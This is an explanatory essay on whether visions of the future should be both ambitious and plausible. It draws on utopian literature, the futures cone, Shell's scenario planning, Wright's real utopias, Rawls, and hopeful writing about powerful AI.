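# Should writing about the future be both utopian and plausible?

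## What the question asks and the terms it needs

Writing about the long-range future includes novels about ideal societies, stories that planners prepare for governments and companies, and essays in which philosophers and researchers argue about where humanity ought to be heading. Many of these writers hope to change how readers vote, build, invest or study. They are told to describe a future ambitious enough to give readers something to work for and realistic enough that readers believe it could come about. Futures researchers, philosophers and political thinkers disagree about whether one text can do both, and about which matters more when the two conflict.

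Suppose two writers describe the same city in 2050. One, a cautious planner, describes a city where the average commute is four minutes shorter and every bus takes every bank card. Residents believe it at once, but none of them would give up a free evening to bring it about. The other, who is bolder, describes a city without poverty, illness, loneliness or boredom. Most residents would gladly move there, but they would not vote for a new tax to help build it, because they cannot see how their own city could become that one.

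*We face alternative health futures* (Hancock, 2019) draws on a career spent partly in helping people think about the future of health. In Hancock's experience, people dislike exploring a future of decline or collapse but, when asked, call it plausible and even quite likely. They often see a "green" transformation of society as healthy and desirable, but not all that plausible or feasible. This is a practitioner's impression, without counts, but it illustrates how the futures people want can differ from the ones they believe in.

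### From More's island to the planners' scenarios

Thomas More gave the genre its name in 1516 with *Utopia*, a short Latin book about an invented island whose people live communally and without private property. The title puns on Greek compounds meaning "no place" and "good place", so the word has always carried the suspicion that the good society doesn't exist. More set the island in his own time, not in the future. Montfort explains in *Writing the Future With Utopias* that scholars of the genre apply the word to any invented society that serves as an alternative to existing ones, even a bad one. Advice to writers needs a narrower sense, in which a utopian vision describes a future much better than the present and presents it as worth wanting.

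In *Looking Backward* (1888), a utopia by the American novelist Edward Bellamy, a man falls into a trance in 1887 and wakes in the Boston of 2000, where the nation owns industry and every citizen draws an equal share of its output. Bellamy included everyday details, such as a waterproof cover that comes down over the sidewalks when it rains, so that nobody needs an umbrella. Montfort reports that the book sold a million copies in two years and prompted dozens of clubs for discussing its ideas and more than 150 books in reply, some of them hostile. The clubs lasted only a few years, but people who think that describing a better society can move readers to act often cite the episode.

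In the twentieth century, writing about the future passed from novelists to professionals. *Futures Studies as Human and Social Activity* recounts how H. G. Wells, who had written both utopias and scientific romances, called for experts in foresight in a 1932 BBC talk. After 1945 the American military employed such experts. Herman Kahn, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a think tank with close ties to the US Air Force, wrote connected stories about how wars and crises might unfold, which became known as "scenarios". The oil company Shell adopted the method for its planning, and other companies and governments followed. *How to visualise futures studies concepts* (Gall, Vallet and Yannou, 2022) sketches this history.

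Computer scientists are among the latest to adopt scenarios. In *Scenarios in Computing Research*, Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues searched a large library of computing papers from January 2015 to January 2025 and found 59 that used scenarios to explore an emerging technology. The number rose from an average of two a year between 2015 and 2020 to fifteen in 2024. Twenty-one were mainly about AI, and twenty of those date from 2022 or later.

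### Possible, plausible, probable, feasible, preferable

Much of the disagreement comes from words that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech. Futures researchers usually distinguish them with a diagram called the futures cone. The present is at the tip, and the cone widens over time because the range of things that might happen grows. Norman Henchey, a Canadian futurist, supplied the terms "possible", "plausible", "probable" and "preferable" in 1978. Charles Taylor published a "cone of plausibility" for the US Army War College in 1990, and Trevor Hancock and Clement Bezold put Henchey's four terms into a cone in 1994. The Australian foresight scholar Joseph Voros then developed the version that most people now copy, and he recounts its history in *The Futures Cone, use and history* (2017).

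For Voros, a possible future might happen, perhaps only with knowledge that nobody has yet. A plausible future could happen given our current understanding of how nature and society work. In practice, this means someone can tell a causal story that informed people find credible. A probable future is likely to happen, and a careful speaker can estimate its probability as a number. Every probable future is also plausible, and every plausible future is also possible. A preferable future is one that somebody thinks ought to happen, and it can fall anywhere in these categories.

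The cone has no separate band for feasible futures. A future is feasible if identifiable people could bring it about by trying, so calling a future feasible means little unless we know who those people are. Kuusi, Cuhls and Steinmüller therefore tell futures researchers to ask what is feasible from the client's point of view.

It is possible that a city of a million people, with cars on every street today, will have no car owners by 2050, since no law of nature forbids it and every city once managed without cars. Making this future plausible requires a story about how it could happen. For example, the council could stop issuing parking permits in 2028, let the price of the remaining ones climb, and spend the money on trams and shared vans, until by the 2040s too few drivers are left to defend road space for cars. A transport economist could find each step credible. If the story had no trams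 and residents gave up their cars out of goodwill, the future would still be possible but no longer plausible.

The same economist may think it quite improbable. Suppose the policy has to survive six council elections and has a 60 percent chance of surviving each, whatever happened at the one before. Its chance of surviving all six is 0.6 to the sixth power, or a little under 5 percent. The story as a whole is therefore very unlikely to come true, even though each step is more likely than not.

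Whether a future is feasible depends on the powers of whoever tries to bring it about. A council can close streets and raise parking charges, but if only the national parliament can restrict car ownership, a car-free city may be feasible for the two together but not for the council alone. A feasible future can still be improbable, for example if parliament is able to restrict car ownership but unwilling to.

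People can disagree about which futures are preferable. A parent whose child walks to school may long for such a city, and a nurse whose last bus leaves before the night shift ends may dread it. Gall and colleagues redraw the cone and label the preferable region with which group prefers it and why.

The fourteen published cones in the review differ in where they place preferable futures. Voros stretches the region across the whole cone, from the default continuation of today out to ideas people now dismiss as preposterous. The designers Anthony Dunne and Fiona Raby put it where the probable meets the plausible. A cone for teaching about climate change has it further out, between the plausible and the possible. The placement matters to the larger dispute because drawing the region near the center already limits preferable futures to fairly realistic ones.

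A future's category can also change over time. Voros treats every category as a subjective judgment that people make in the present, and *A primer on Futures Studies, foresight and the use of scenarios* (Voros, 2001) works through the stock example of the Moon landing. President Kennedy preferred that future in 1961, when it was possible but not yet plausible because the necessary knowledge did not exist. Engineers created the knowledge during the decade, and the landing became plausible, then probable, and happened in 1969. On this view, a person can make a future plausible by wanting it and working at it. The American futurist James Dator goes further with a "law" that Voros quotes: "any useful idea about the future should appear ridiculous".

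The Moon landing, however, is an example chosen because it succeeded. It shows that an idea can move inward through the cone, but not how many ridiculous ideas never did. The probable band is also less reliable than it looks. Dator used to say that the probable future is the least likely one because, as Hancock (2019) explains in *Future thinking can pay off*, a projection of business as usual assumes that things will carry on much as they are, and they seldom do.

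### Forecasts, scenarios, plans and utopias

A writer could write about the car-free city in four kinds of text, each of which starts from a different question and can go wrong in a different way.

| Kind of text | The writer's question | The car-free city as an example | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast | What will happen, or how likely is it? | "There is a 5 percent chance that no resident will own a car in 2050" | The writer's 5 percent chances come true far more or far less often than one time in twenty |
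| Scenario | How could it come about? | A story that leads from the parking policy of 2028 to the empty garages of 2050 | A step requires people to do something that informed readers do not believe they would do |
| Plan | Who should do what, and when? | A budget and timetable for trams, vans and parking charges | Nobody carries out the steps, or people do and the goal does not follow |
| Utopia | What would be worth wanting? | A day in the life of a street without cars | Readers imagine living there and find that they would rather not |

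Forecasters can check their predictions against what happens, which let Friedman, Baker and colleagues (2017), in *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, use 888,328 geopolitical forecasts to test whether finer-grained probabilities predict better. Scenarios can't be checked this way because their authors never said they would come true. Tetlock and Scoblic (2021), in *Can We Reconcile Narrativist and Probabilistic Modes of Thinking?*, describe a standing disagreement between scenario planners, who hold that possible futures are too numerous for anything but judgments of plausibility, and forecasters, who believe that one can calculate odds. An author who makes no prediction still decides which few stories readers see, and Barnett and colleagues quote the warning that scenarios are "always selective and political".

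Readers misjudge a text when they apply a test meant for another kind of text. Charlotte Perkins Gilman's *Herland* (1915) portrays an isolated country of women who reproduce without men. As a scenario, it fails on basic biology. Gilman's point, in Montfort's reading, was that women can do every kind of work in a society, and a reader can accept that without believing that women could reproduce this way. Bellamy's Boston is harder to classify because it is a real city at a stated date, with an economic system that some readers set out to build. A critic may therefore fairly ask how the Boston of 1887 was supposed to get there.

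According to the survey of typologies in *Scenario types and techniques* (Börjeson, Höjer and colleagues, 2006), the futures scholar Eleonora Masini defined utopias by their difference from the probable and reserved the word "vision" for the study of how a utopia could come about.

### Predictive, explorative and normative scenarios

Many researchers now use Börjeson and colleagues' classification, which sorts scenarios by what the user wants to know and divides each category into two subtypes.

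Predictive scenarios are for users who ask what will happen, either on the most likely course of events or if a specified event occurs. A transport ministry needs this kind to estimate how many cars the city will have in 2035, and how many if fuel prices double. Explorative scenarios are for users who ask what can happen. They usually come in sets of several very different scenarios, about forces the user cannot control or about what might follow from the user's own choices. Normative scenarios start from a target and describe how to reach it. A preserving scenario reaches it by adjusting present arrangements, and a transforming scenario reaches it by breaking up structures that stand in the way. Transforming scenarios usually use backcasting, which means working backwards from the wanted future to the steps that would lead to it from today.

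The words "scenario" and "normative" can both mislead. Börjeson and colleagues deliberately widened "scenario" to include predictions, and remark that Kahn and his co-author Anthony Wiener would have rejected this. Kahn's narrower usage is safer for judging visions of the future because it separates what could happen from what will. Kishita, Höjer and Quist (2024), in *Consolidating backcasting*, stress that the author of a normative scenario works out how to meet a goal without having to judge whether the goal is good. A motorists' association that opposes car-free cities could therefore commission a normative scenario about how a city might become car-free.

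According to the futurist Michael Marien, cited in Goeminne and Mutombo's *The field of scenarios*, people who study probable and possible futures are often at odds with those who concentrate on preferred ones.

### Four positions and where they part

Four camps disagree about how to write about a better future. The first holds that a vision is useful only if it is both ambitious and credible, since readers will not work for a future they find dull or unbelievable. The second puts plausibility first and holds that writers should find out what could happen, then fit their hopes within those limits. The third puts ambition first because it considers today's sense of the plausible too narrow to decide what is worth wanting. The fourth holds that nobody should describe an ideal future in detail, and that writers do better to work on present wrongs or on keeping later choices open.

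They part on these questions:

- Can one scenario state both what its author wants and what its author thinks would happen, without misleading readers about either? Anyone who asks for ambition and credibility together needs the answer to be yes.
- How well can informed people judge, ahead of time, what is plausible? If they are reliably too timid, the case for putting plausibility first weakens.
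- Do hopeful visions make people act, or does the pleasure of imagining a good outcome take the place of effort?
- Does added detail help readers find the weak step in a story, or does it make the story feel likelier than it is?
- What became of bold goals that informed people thought out of reach at the time, counting the failures along with the Moon landings?
- Who may say which future is preferable, when most of the people who would live in it have not been born?

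## The case for visions that are both ambitious and credible

Advocates of visions that are both ambitious and credible start from the fact that readers have limited free time and many other things they care about. On this view, readers have reason to work for a future only if it is worth the effort and their effort could affect whether it happens. A city with slightly shorter commutes is too small an improvement to be worth the work, and readers' efforts would not bring about a city without poverty or illness. Writers who want readers to act should therefore describe futures that meet both conditions.

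### Value and the change in probability

Decision theory, the study of rational choice, combines ambition and credibility by multiplication. The gain from an effort is the value of the outcome times how much the effort changes the chance of success. The value is how much better the outcome would be than what would happen otherwise, on whatever scale the reader uses.

Suppose a residents' group can give a year of its spare time to one of three campaigns. All the numbers are illustrative.

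| Campaign | Value | Chance without the group | Chance with the group | Change | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A night bus to the hospital | 10 | 60% | 65% | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| A city without private cars by 2050 | 100 | 5% | 8% | 0.03 | 3 |
| A city where nobody is ever unhappy | 1,000 | 0% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.1 |

On these numbers, the group should work for the car-free city, even though it will probably fail. The night bus is much more likely to happen, but it was likely to happen anyway, so a year of work on it adds little. A low probability is therefore not by itself a reason to reject a goal, but being unable to raise that probability would be. The calculation gives an average over many such years, though, and a group that would dissolve after one defeat may reasonably try for the bus first.

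Different numbers would change the order. If a year of campaigning raised the chance of a car-free city by only 0.004, the gain would be 0.4 and the night bus would rank first. If it raised the chance of universal happiness by 0.01, the gain would be 10 and the perfect city would rank first. The perfect city ranks above the car-free one if the group's work raises the chance of universal happiness by more than 0.003.

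The choice therefore depends on whether anyone can tell a shift of 0.0001 from one of 0.003, and a credible story helps with that. The route to the car-free city runs through six council elections. If the volunteers could raise the parking policy's chance at each from 60 to 65 percent, its chance of surviving all six would rise from a little under 5 percent to about 7.5 percent, which is roughly the change in the table. Someone who knows local politics can dispute the 65 percent, but no one can dispute an estimate for the city without unhappiness in the same way, because its story has no steps. A writer who may also set the value freely can make any remote goal rank first, because at a value of a million, one chance in ten thousand is worth 100.

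The arithmetic still leaves one alternative to ambitious visions, which is to rely on small gains. In *Protopia*, the technology writer Kevin Kelly recommends trying to make the world only 1 or 2 percent better each year and letting the improvements compound. At 1 percent a year, things get twice as good in about seventy years, and at 2 percent they get seven times as good in a century. By the table's figures, a group that won support for something like the night bus every year would match the car-free campaign after six years. Kelly's advice is sound wherever small gains add up to the large one, so the case for ambition depends on there being some goals that small gains don't add up to.

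### Tests for a real utopia

The American sociologist Erik Olin Wright thought some goals were both ambitious and credible, and he spent the last decades of his career studying how to pursue them. From 1992 he directed the Real Utopias Project, which studied designs for new institutions. In *Real Utopias as Destination, Process and Strategy*, Wright admits that "real utopia" is a contradiction in terms, but he keeps the phrase because he wants the tension. Wright (2008) introduced a seminar in *Envisioning Real Utopias* by pairing the proverb that where there's a will there's a way with the one that the road to hell is paved with good intentions. He wrote that he wanted "utopian destinations that have accessible waystations".

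His book, also called *Envisioning Real Utopias* (2010), judges alternatives to existing institutions by three tests:

- **Desirability.** Would the alternative serve the right moral principles? Wright (2012), in *Envisioning Real Utopias*, a lecture at the London School of Economics, starts with equality, by which he means that everyone would have broadly equal access to what a flourishing life requires.
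- **Viability.** If people set it up, would it produce the results they wanted, and keep producing them without side effects that undo the good?
- **Achievability.** Could people get there from here, given who holds power and what they would do to stop it?

Some desirable arrangements would collapse, and some workable ones have no route from the present. Wright thought it was worth studying whether an arrangement would work even where no route to it was in sight, partly because what people can achieve depends on what they believe could work. Wright (2012), in *Transforming Capitalism through Real Utopias*, opens with two opposing slogans, Margaret Thatcher's "There is no alternative" and the World Social Forum's "Another world is possible".

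One of Wright's cases is the public library. Bookshops distribute books by ability to pay, while libraries lend them to whoever asks, with a waiting list when too many people want the same one. Wright finds this desirable because it is deeply egalitarian, since a day of waiting counts the same for everyone. Libraries are also viable. They have lasted for generations in capitalist countries, and a well-funded one can order more copies when a waiting list grows long. They are clearly achievable because they already exist. Participatory budgeting, a newer case, shows more clearly how such an institution can come about. In Porto Alegre, Brazil, the Workers' Party won the mayor's office in 1988 and began letting residents' assemblies set priorities for part of the city's investment.

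An existing case is strong evidence that something can work at its current scale, but much weaker evidence that it can work at a larger one. For example, a society that distributed food the way libraries distribute books would face problems that libraries haven't solved, because food can't be returned after use. Wright concedes that his cases are impure. Libraries can be elitist in how they spend money, and worker cooperatives, firms whose employees own and govern them, sometimes hire temporary staff who get no vote.

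Wright would answer a gradualist such as Kelly with his distinction between two sorts of reform. Food stamps reduce hunger, and he counts them as an improvement, but they don't change the system that produces it. An unconditional basic income, a regular payment to everyone that covers basic needs, would also reduce hunger, and it would be a working part of the different society he wants. Both reforms are modest next to a utopia, but only the basic income brings it closer, and a reformer needs some idea of that utopia to tell them apart.

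The last test is the hardest to pass. Crooked Timber's *Erik Wright on Envisioning Real Utopias* (2007), an outline of the book on an academic group blog, lists three strategies for achieving such utopias. A ruptural strategy breaks with existing institutions, an interstitial one builds alternatives in the gaps they leave, and a symbiotic one looks for reforms that also solve a problem for those in power. Libraries and cooperatives mostly grew through the last two. Neither has yet moved a whole economy beyond capitalism, so the change in probability is hard to estimate for Wright's largest goal, even though that goal's value is hard to deny.

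### How realistic is a "realistic utopia"?

The political philosopher John Rawls required less than Wright on how to reach a better society. Seven Pillars Institute's *Realistic Utopia* quotes his description of political philosophy as "probing the limits of practical political possibility". In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he adopted Jean-Jacques Rousseau's formula of taking people as they are and laws as they might be. A vision can therefore be ambitious about institutions as long as it is realistic about human nature. A car-free city could meet this standard if ordinary, fairly selfish residents took the tram because the rules made it the easier choice, however odd those rules look today. It would fail if it relied on residents giving up their cars out of pure goodwill.

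Rawls held that hope for our society rests on believing that a reasonably just, though not perfect, democracy can exist. Without that belief, he suggested, political philosophy might have no point. He described a society that could exist and last, but he didn't say who would bring it about or when. In Wright's terms, he addressed whether such a society is desirable and viable but mostly left aside whether it is achievable, so a person can share his hope without knowing how to act on it.

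In *Rawls's Realistic Utopianism*, Pasquali (2009) traces the roles of desirability and feasibility through Rawls's three main books and finds that these roles changed as he tried to give his principles more practical significance. The compromise is clearest in the last book, where the just world order includes "decent" peoples who respect basic human rights but don't give all their citizens an equal political say. Rawls defended this as proper toleration between peoples. To many liberal readers, he seemed to have weakened his ideal to make it more feasible.

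### Hopeful writing about AI

Some of the most direct appeals for such visions now come from people worried about technology. *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology*, from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit better known for its warnings about AI and nuclear weapons, calls for "plausible, aspirational, hopeful visions" of a future worth steering towards. Emilia Javorsky, who directs the institute's Futures program, recalls in Scientific American's *How New Science Fiction Could Help Us Improve AI* that every early article about its work on AI risk had a Terminator in it. Kelly argues that stories of collapse are more common because they are more exciting and easier to write, since a skyscraper has far more ways to fall down than to stand up.

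In 2022 the institute ran a worldbuilding contest. Every entry had to be set in 2045, at least five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. Entrants had to supply a timeline of events leading up to that year. In some of the resulting worlds AI distributed goods fairly, and in others people belonged to digital nations without territory. Entrants also had to assume that no major war or other global catastrophe had happened, so they didn't have to explain how the world had avoided one. The institute's later projects cover the dangers more fully. *Tomorrow's AI*, from August 2025, has thirteen scenarios, some good and some bad, and a course from the same year teaches backcasting, or working backward from a desired 2035.

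The institute mentions *Star Trek* and the innovation it may have sparked as evidence that such stories do good. This is an anecdote about one famous success. Psychologists have since tested in experiments how hopeful images affect effort.

The best-known vision by someone who builds AI is *Machines of Loving Grace* by Dario Amodei (2024), who runs the AI company Anthropic. It describes what could go right in the five to ten years after the arrival of "powerful AI", by which he meant a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work on its own for days or weeks, and running in millions of copies. He called this "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". The essay covers health, mental illness, poverty, peace and the meaning of work. Amodei called all of it guesswork, but he was concrete because he thought a detailed vision would advance discussion more than a cautious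 one.

Dario Amodei's essay "Machines of Loving Grace" is more credible than a wish list because it explains what would slow down even AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses." Cells and animals grow at their own pace, some questions lack data, and some systems are too chaotic to predict. Laws, clinical trials and resistance to change also slow progress, and physics sets limits. Amodei expects AI to find ways around some of these obstacles in time. He estimates that biology could move about ten times faster, making fifty to a hundred years of progress in five to ten. A biologist could dispute that estimate by identifying a step that would take longer.

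Amodei also explained why he so seldom wrote about AI's benefits. He thought market forces would deliver most of them whatever he said, while the risks were open to influence, so effort spent on risks would change more. He also thought that a company praising its own product sounds like propaganda, that leaders who talk about AGI like prophets are dangerous, and that a science-fiction tone makes serious claims feel unreal. *Positive visions for AI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, similarly attributes part of the decline in talk about AI's upside to people in policy work avoiding the subject so they look less weird.

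Describing the benefits of AI can be useful even if they are coming anyway. Amodei argues that fear isn't enough to get people through a dangerous period and that they need something to fight for. The value of preventing a catastrophe also depends on how good the future it saves would be. Suppose people can cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. If the future they would save is worth 10, the expected gain is 0.1, and if it is worth 100, the expected gain is 1. A credible account of how good things could get therefore strengthens the case for work on risk, even if it adds nothing to the case for building AI faster. Amodei has since written mainly about risk, most fully in *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), an essay on the dangers of powerful AI and how to meet them.

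The argument's weakest point is its claim that the benefits are more or less inevitable. The philosopher William MacAskill argues in *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) that humanity could avoid every catastrophe and still end up far short of what was possible. Suppose, again with invented figures, that humanity has an 80 percent chance of survival and that the future after survival has an expected value of 10 out of 100. Raising the chance of survival to 90 percent would increase the overall expected value from 8 to 9, while raising the value of the surviving future to 20 would increase it from 8 to 16. The example shows that if a good future needs deliberate direction, a description of what to aim for is useful in its own right.

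In *Principles for a New Utopianism* (2026), Stephen Cave, a philosopher who directs a Cambridge research centre on the future of intelligence, argues for visions that are both ambitious and credible. He thinks averting apocalypse isn't enough and that societies must decide which transformations they want from AGI. Drawing on the upheavals of the twentieth century, he recommends a pragmatic utopianism of "humility and hope". The humility is warranted because that century's most confident utopians did enormous harm. He asks how AGI could help establish the conditions for human flourishing, without describing a finished utopia. The essay appeared on the DeepMind Institute, a platform that researchers at Google and Google DeepMind started. The platform carries a notice that its pieces aren't Google's official view.

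Who publishes a hopeful vision matters, because credible details can help sell a vision as well as inform readers. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026), a critical study of essays on AGI, argues that the essays' specific technical claims serve partly to make the larger vision believable. It draws on sociologists of technology who found that a promise attracts money, talent and legitimacy, which make it likelier to come true. That helps readers who want the promised future and works against those who would rather the money went elsewhere. *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine* (2025), an analysis of the language AI executives use, identifies the two most common themes as a nearly utopian future and technology as the inevitable driver of progress. Readers who believe progress is inevitable have little reason to work for it, so combining these themes is a poor way to rouse them.

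### Is it only a compromise?

Critics suspect that a vision meant to be both plausible and inspiring will fail at both, because realism makes the goal too modest to motivate anyone while the remaining ambition still puts off planners. The reception of Wright's book gives them some support. *Erik Olin Wright's Envisioning Real Utopias*, a mocking review in the magazine *Dissent*, ridicules its numbered lists, acronyms and shifting sets of criteria, and complains largely that it is too dull for a book about utopia.

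A vision of the future can often be made more credible without becoming less ambitious, so combining the two need not be a compromise. Adding the parking permits, the trams and the six elections to the story of the car-free city makes it more credible, and the city at the end is still car-free. Leaving out these steps saves the writer effort but doesn't make the vision more ambitious.

When ambition and credibility conflict, as they sometimes do, doubling a goal's value increases the gain as long as it cuts the change in probability by less than half. The car-free city has a gain of 3. A goal worth twice as much, 200, would have a gain of 4 if the change in probability were 0.02, but only 2 if it were 0.01. The boldest vision would be best if credibility always fell slowly as goals grew, and the most modest would be best if it always fell quickly. Ambitious but credible visions are best only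 where credibility falls slowly at first and then steeply, as it does in the table. Whether credibility falls this way is an empirical question, and defenders of such visions have mostly assumed that it does.

Another defence keeps the ambition but gives up certainty. *Utopia and the socialist imagination* (McManus, 2026), a review of David Albertson and Jason Blakely's new book on utopian thought, praises "hope without guarantees" as a path between blind optimism and the inertia that passes for realism. Someone who spends a year on a goal with an 8 percent chance of success has that kind of hope.

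The objection has more force against existing texts than against the idea itself. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a survey on the Effective Altruism Forum, finds that most hopeful writing about life after AGI describes where humanity ends up without explaining how it gets there. This writing skips the years when AI is advancing quickly, institutions are unready and power is contested, which is when a reader's effort could make the most difference. The survey also criticizes the common promise to cure cancer and solve energy because it leaves out hard questions, such as who governs and what happens to goods like status that abundance can't multiply.

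Storytelling pushes writers in the same direction, because a good town gives a screenwriter little to work with and a parking policy gives even less. In the winning script of a 2022 screenwriting contest that the Future of Life Institute backed, AI serves everyone in a town equally well, and the plot starts when somebody is murdered.

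## The case for putting plausibility first

The main reason for putting plausibility first is that people often have to decide before they know which future they will get, and the right decision depends on what happens, whatever they would like to happen. Suppose the council in the city with the car-free campaign must choose this year whether to build a hospital car park that will last forty years. If residents still drive in 2050, patients will need it. If they don't, the council will have wasted the money. Councillors who leave it out because they want a car-free city risk inconveniencing patients for the sake of a future that has about a 5 percent chance of happening.

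Hope also makes it harder to judge what the world will do. In strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*, Art Kleiner, a management writer, recalls helping an internet provider write four scenarios during the dot-com boom. Three described easy success. In the fourth, called "Gruel", investors stopped funding internet companies. Kleiner couldn't get the managers to dwell on Gruel, which would have meant saving cash and spending less. Funding then stopped, and the company went under. Kleiner picked this example knowing how it ended, but others have noticed the same habit in firms that survived. In *Living in the Futures*, a history of scenario planning at Shell, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) write that a company's official view of the future tends to be both optimistic and familiar.

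Readers also lose trust in a writer who mixes hopes with expectations, because they can't tell which steps the writer believes will happen and which are only wishes. *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of the climate scenarios that 24 large Australian companies published. Most of the companies gave little detail about their assumptions, and their scenarios used such different temperatures and data that investors struggled to compare them. This left room for a company to pick a future that made it look good. *Anticipating futures* (Townend, Baden and colleagues, 2025) advises anyone presenting a future to distinguish what is known, what is probable, what rests on judgment and what is speculation.

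### Wack's method at Shell

The French economist Pierre Wack ran Shell's scenario work for most of the 1970s and explained it in *Scenarios* (1985), an article in the Harvard Business Review. Wack argued that forecasts are usually right because forecasters assume that tomorrow will resemble today, but that this assumption fails just when a company most needs a warning. In the summer of 1981, the median forecast of five prominent forecasters was that the American economy would grow by 2.1 percent in 1982, but it shrank by 1.8 percent. Wack wanted managers to understand the uncertainty they faced, since he didn't think hiring better forecasters would solve the problem.

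He first separated what is predetermined from what is uncertain. A future event is predetermined if its cause has already happened. When heavy monsoon rain falls on the upper Ganges, anyone who knows the river and hears about the rain can predict that the flood will reach Rishikesh within two days and Allahabad three or four days after that.

Shell's planners skipped this step in their first full set of scenarios, in 1971. They wrote four, varying economic growth, the taxes that oil-producing governments charged, and the use of coal and nuclear power. Each was consistent, but managers couldn't see how to use them. The planners then studied what each oil-producing country would want. Iran's reserves would soon begin to shrink, so it would gain more by raising prices than by pumping more. Saudi Arabia had plenty of oil but would earn more than its government could usefully spend, and inflation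 would erode its savings while oil left in the ground kept its value. No major exporter had both ample reserves and a use for all the income from pumping them. American, European and Japanese demand for imported oil was climbing. The planners concluded that a disruption was coming, although they didn't know when it would come or how governments would respond.

Most of Shell's managers expected to go on drilling wells, building refineries and ordering tankers. So in September 1972, the planners presented a second set of stories showing what would have to happen for the managers to be right. One of these stories worked by making the managers' own expectations look implausible, since it required three miracles. First, explorers would have to find enough oil in every major region at once. Shell's own exploration staff gave each region a 30 percent chance, so if the regions were independent, the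 chance that even three would all succeed was less than 3 percent. Second, the producing countries would have to use up their reserves to suit their customers. Third, there could be no wars, accidents or surges in demand, because nobody would have any spare oil to cover them.

Wack considered a scenario successful only if it changed the assumptions that managers acted on. By that standard the 1972 set mostly failed, since at most a third of Shell's main decision centers acted on it. In 1973 the planners tailored the message to each group's worries, telling exploration managers that they were about to lose most of their concessions and refiners that their industry was about to become low-growth. Wack also came to think that the six stories in the 1972 set were far too many. In the second article, he recalls telling a well-known futurist that his set of six was beautifully written and "impenetrable".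 Shell's planners had settled on three scenarios by the mid-1970s and used two from 1989.

### What the scenarios did for Shell in 1973

In October 1973, during a war between Israel and its neighbors, Arab oil producers imposed an embargo, and the price of oil soared. Shell's planners had expected the disruption in 1975, when an agreement on oil prices was due to end, but the managers who had listened to them were still better prepared than most of the industry. In its own account of forty years of scenarios, Shell (2013) claims it gained billions of dollars by selling refineries and other installations or choosing not to replace them. Forbes had called Shell the "Ugly Sister" of the oil industry in the late 1960s, but by Kleiner's account it became one of the two companies that pulled ahead of the rest.

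Accounts differ on what Shell's planners foresaw. According to strategy+business, they warned in 1972 and early 1973 that oil could rise from $2 a barrel to as much as $10, and by 1975 it had reached $13. Michael Jefferson, who joined Shell as chief economist in January 1974, reviewed the scenario books for *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition* (2022). The highest price in the January 1973 book is $6.15, in a scenario named "Energy Crisis". Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick*, credit the planners with foreseeing a tripling of prices, but write that the company ignored them because a small group in London had involved too few of its top leaders. Together, these accounts suggest that the planners were right about the cause and direction of the change, underestimated its size, and were heeded by a minority.

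Nobody can say how Shell would have done without its scenarios, and they also led the company into mistakes. In one scenario from 1971, coal and nuclear power took a much larger share of the world's energy. In 1973 Shell bought half of Gulf General Atomics, which was developing a new type of reactor. It gave up its stake in 1981 after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably.

Jefferson also calls Wack and his colleague Ted Newland "incorrigible optimists". Both took seriously a scenario that most of the team thought unrealistic, "A New Belle Epoque", named after the decades of peace and prosperity in Europe before 1905. Jefferson has a grievance, since only one colleague supported his hunch in 1976 that the Shah of Iran would fall, which happened in 1979. If he is right, though, hope can bias even planners whose method is meant to keep it out.

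In Jefferson's experience, the scenarios were mainly useful for keeping Shell out of bad investments. In 1981, for example, senior managers were pressing the refinery planners to justify an expansion, and Jefferson used a scenario called "Hard Times" to dissuade them. This is better evidence for the method than the oil shock, because it doesn't depend on anyone having predicted a dramatic event. Planners who describe a credible bad year give colleagues a reason to question plans they are enthusiastic about.

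### Testing whether a story is plausible

Writers who put plausibility first need a way to judge it. Wiek, Keeler and colleagues (2013), in *Plausibility indications in future scenarios*, treat it as a central standard for judging scenarios and look for signs that there is enough evidence to say a scenario could occur. Planners commonly use four tests of plausibility, and each can give the wrong answer.

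The story has to be **internally consistent**. Shell's planners distrusted computer models but used numbers to check for this. If the car-free city's trams must carry 300,000 extra passengers a day but its budget buys trams for only 50,000, the story contradicts itself. Passing this test proves little, because Shell's four scenarios from 1971 were all consistent and still useless.

A plausible story needs a causal path from today, and the writer has to explain why someone would take each step. The three-miracles story failed mainly because it needed governments to act against their own interests for years. Wack at first let his team keep any story that was logically possible, but this left too many to use.

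A step in an imagined future is easier to believe if something like it has already happened. Venice shows that a city can work without cars, though its canals make it a poor guide for a city on a plain. Relying too heavily on precedent would rule out anything that has never happened before.

**Expert review.** Outsiders can spot a step that the writers missed, but their own loyalties can affect their judgment. Chermack and colleagues summarize a case study of NASA's Johnson Space Center, where a new director asked for a twenty-year strategy in 2005. A team from outside the center's leadership wrote three scenarios that included private spaceflight. Many leaders thought it was unrealistic for companies to fly people into space, and at a retreat in 2006 they replaced the scenarios with their own, in which the center kept its historic role. In 2020 the private company SpaceX carried NASA astronauts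 to the International Space Station. Discussions of the rejected scenarios later helped lead to partnerships with industry.

Judgments of plausibility also depend on how a scenario is made. In *The Plausibility of Future Scenarios*, Schmidt-Scheele (2020) ran an experiment on how users decide whether to believe a scenario, a question earlier research had mostly skipped, and explains how their judgments vary with the method used to make it. Judging plausibility also gets harder the further ahead a scenario is set. The philosopher Alfred Nordmann points out in *(Im)Plausibility2* that someone reading about 2045 has to judge what would be plausible in an imagined world, which is itself only more or less plausible as a successor to ours. An economist can say whether today's council would close a street, but it is harder to say whether a council would ban delivery vans in a city that gave up cars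 ten years earlier, because the people involved have never existed. The tests are therefore strongest for the first steps of a story and weakest for the distant society that a utopian vision describes.

### Should a scenario carry a probability?

Herman Kahn's American followers came to assign likelihoods to their scenarios, while French planners concentrated on what ought to happen. According to Wilkinson and Kupers, Wack and Newland at Shell knew both traditions and followed neither. They asked that scenarios be plausible, and Shell generally avoided saying which future it preferred.

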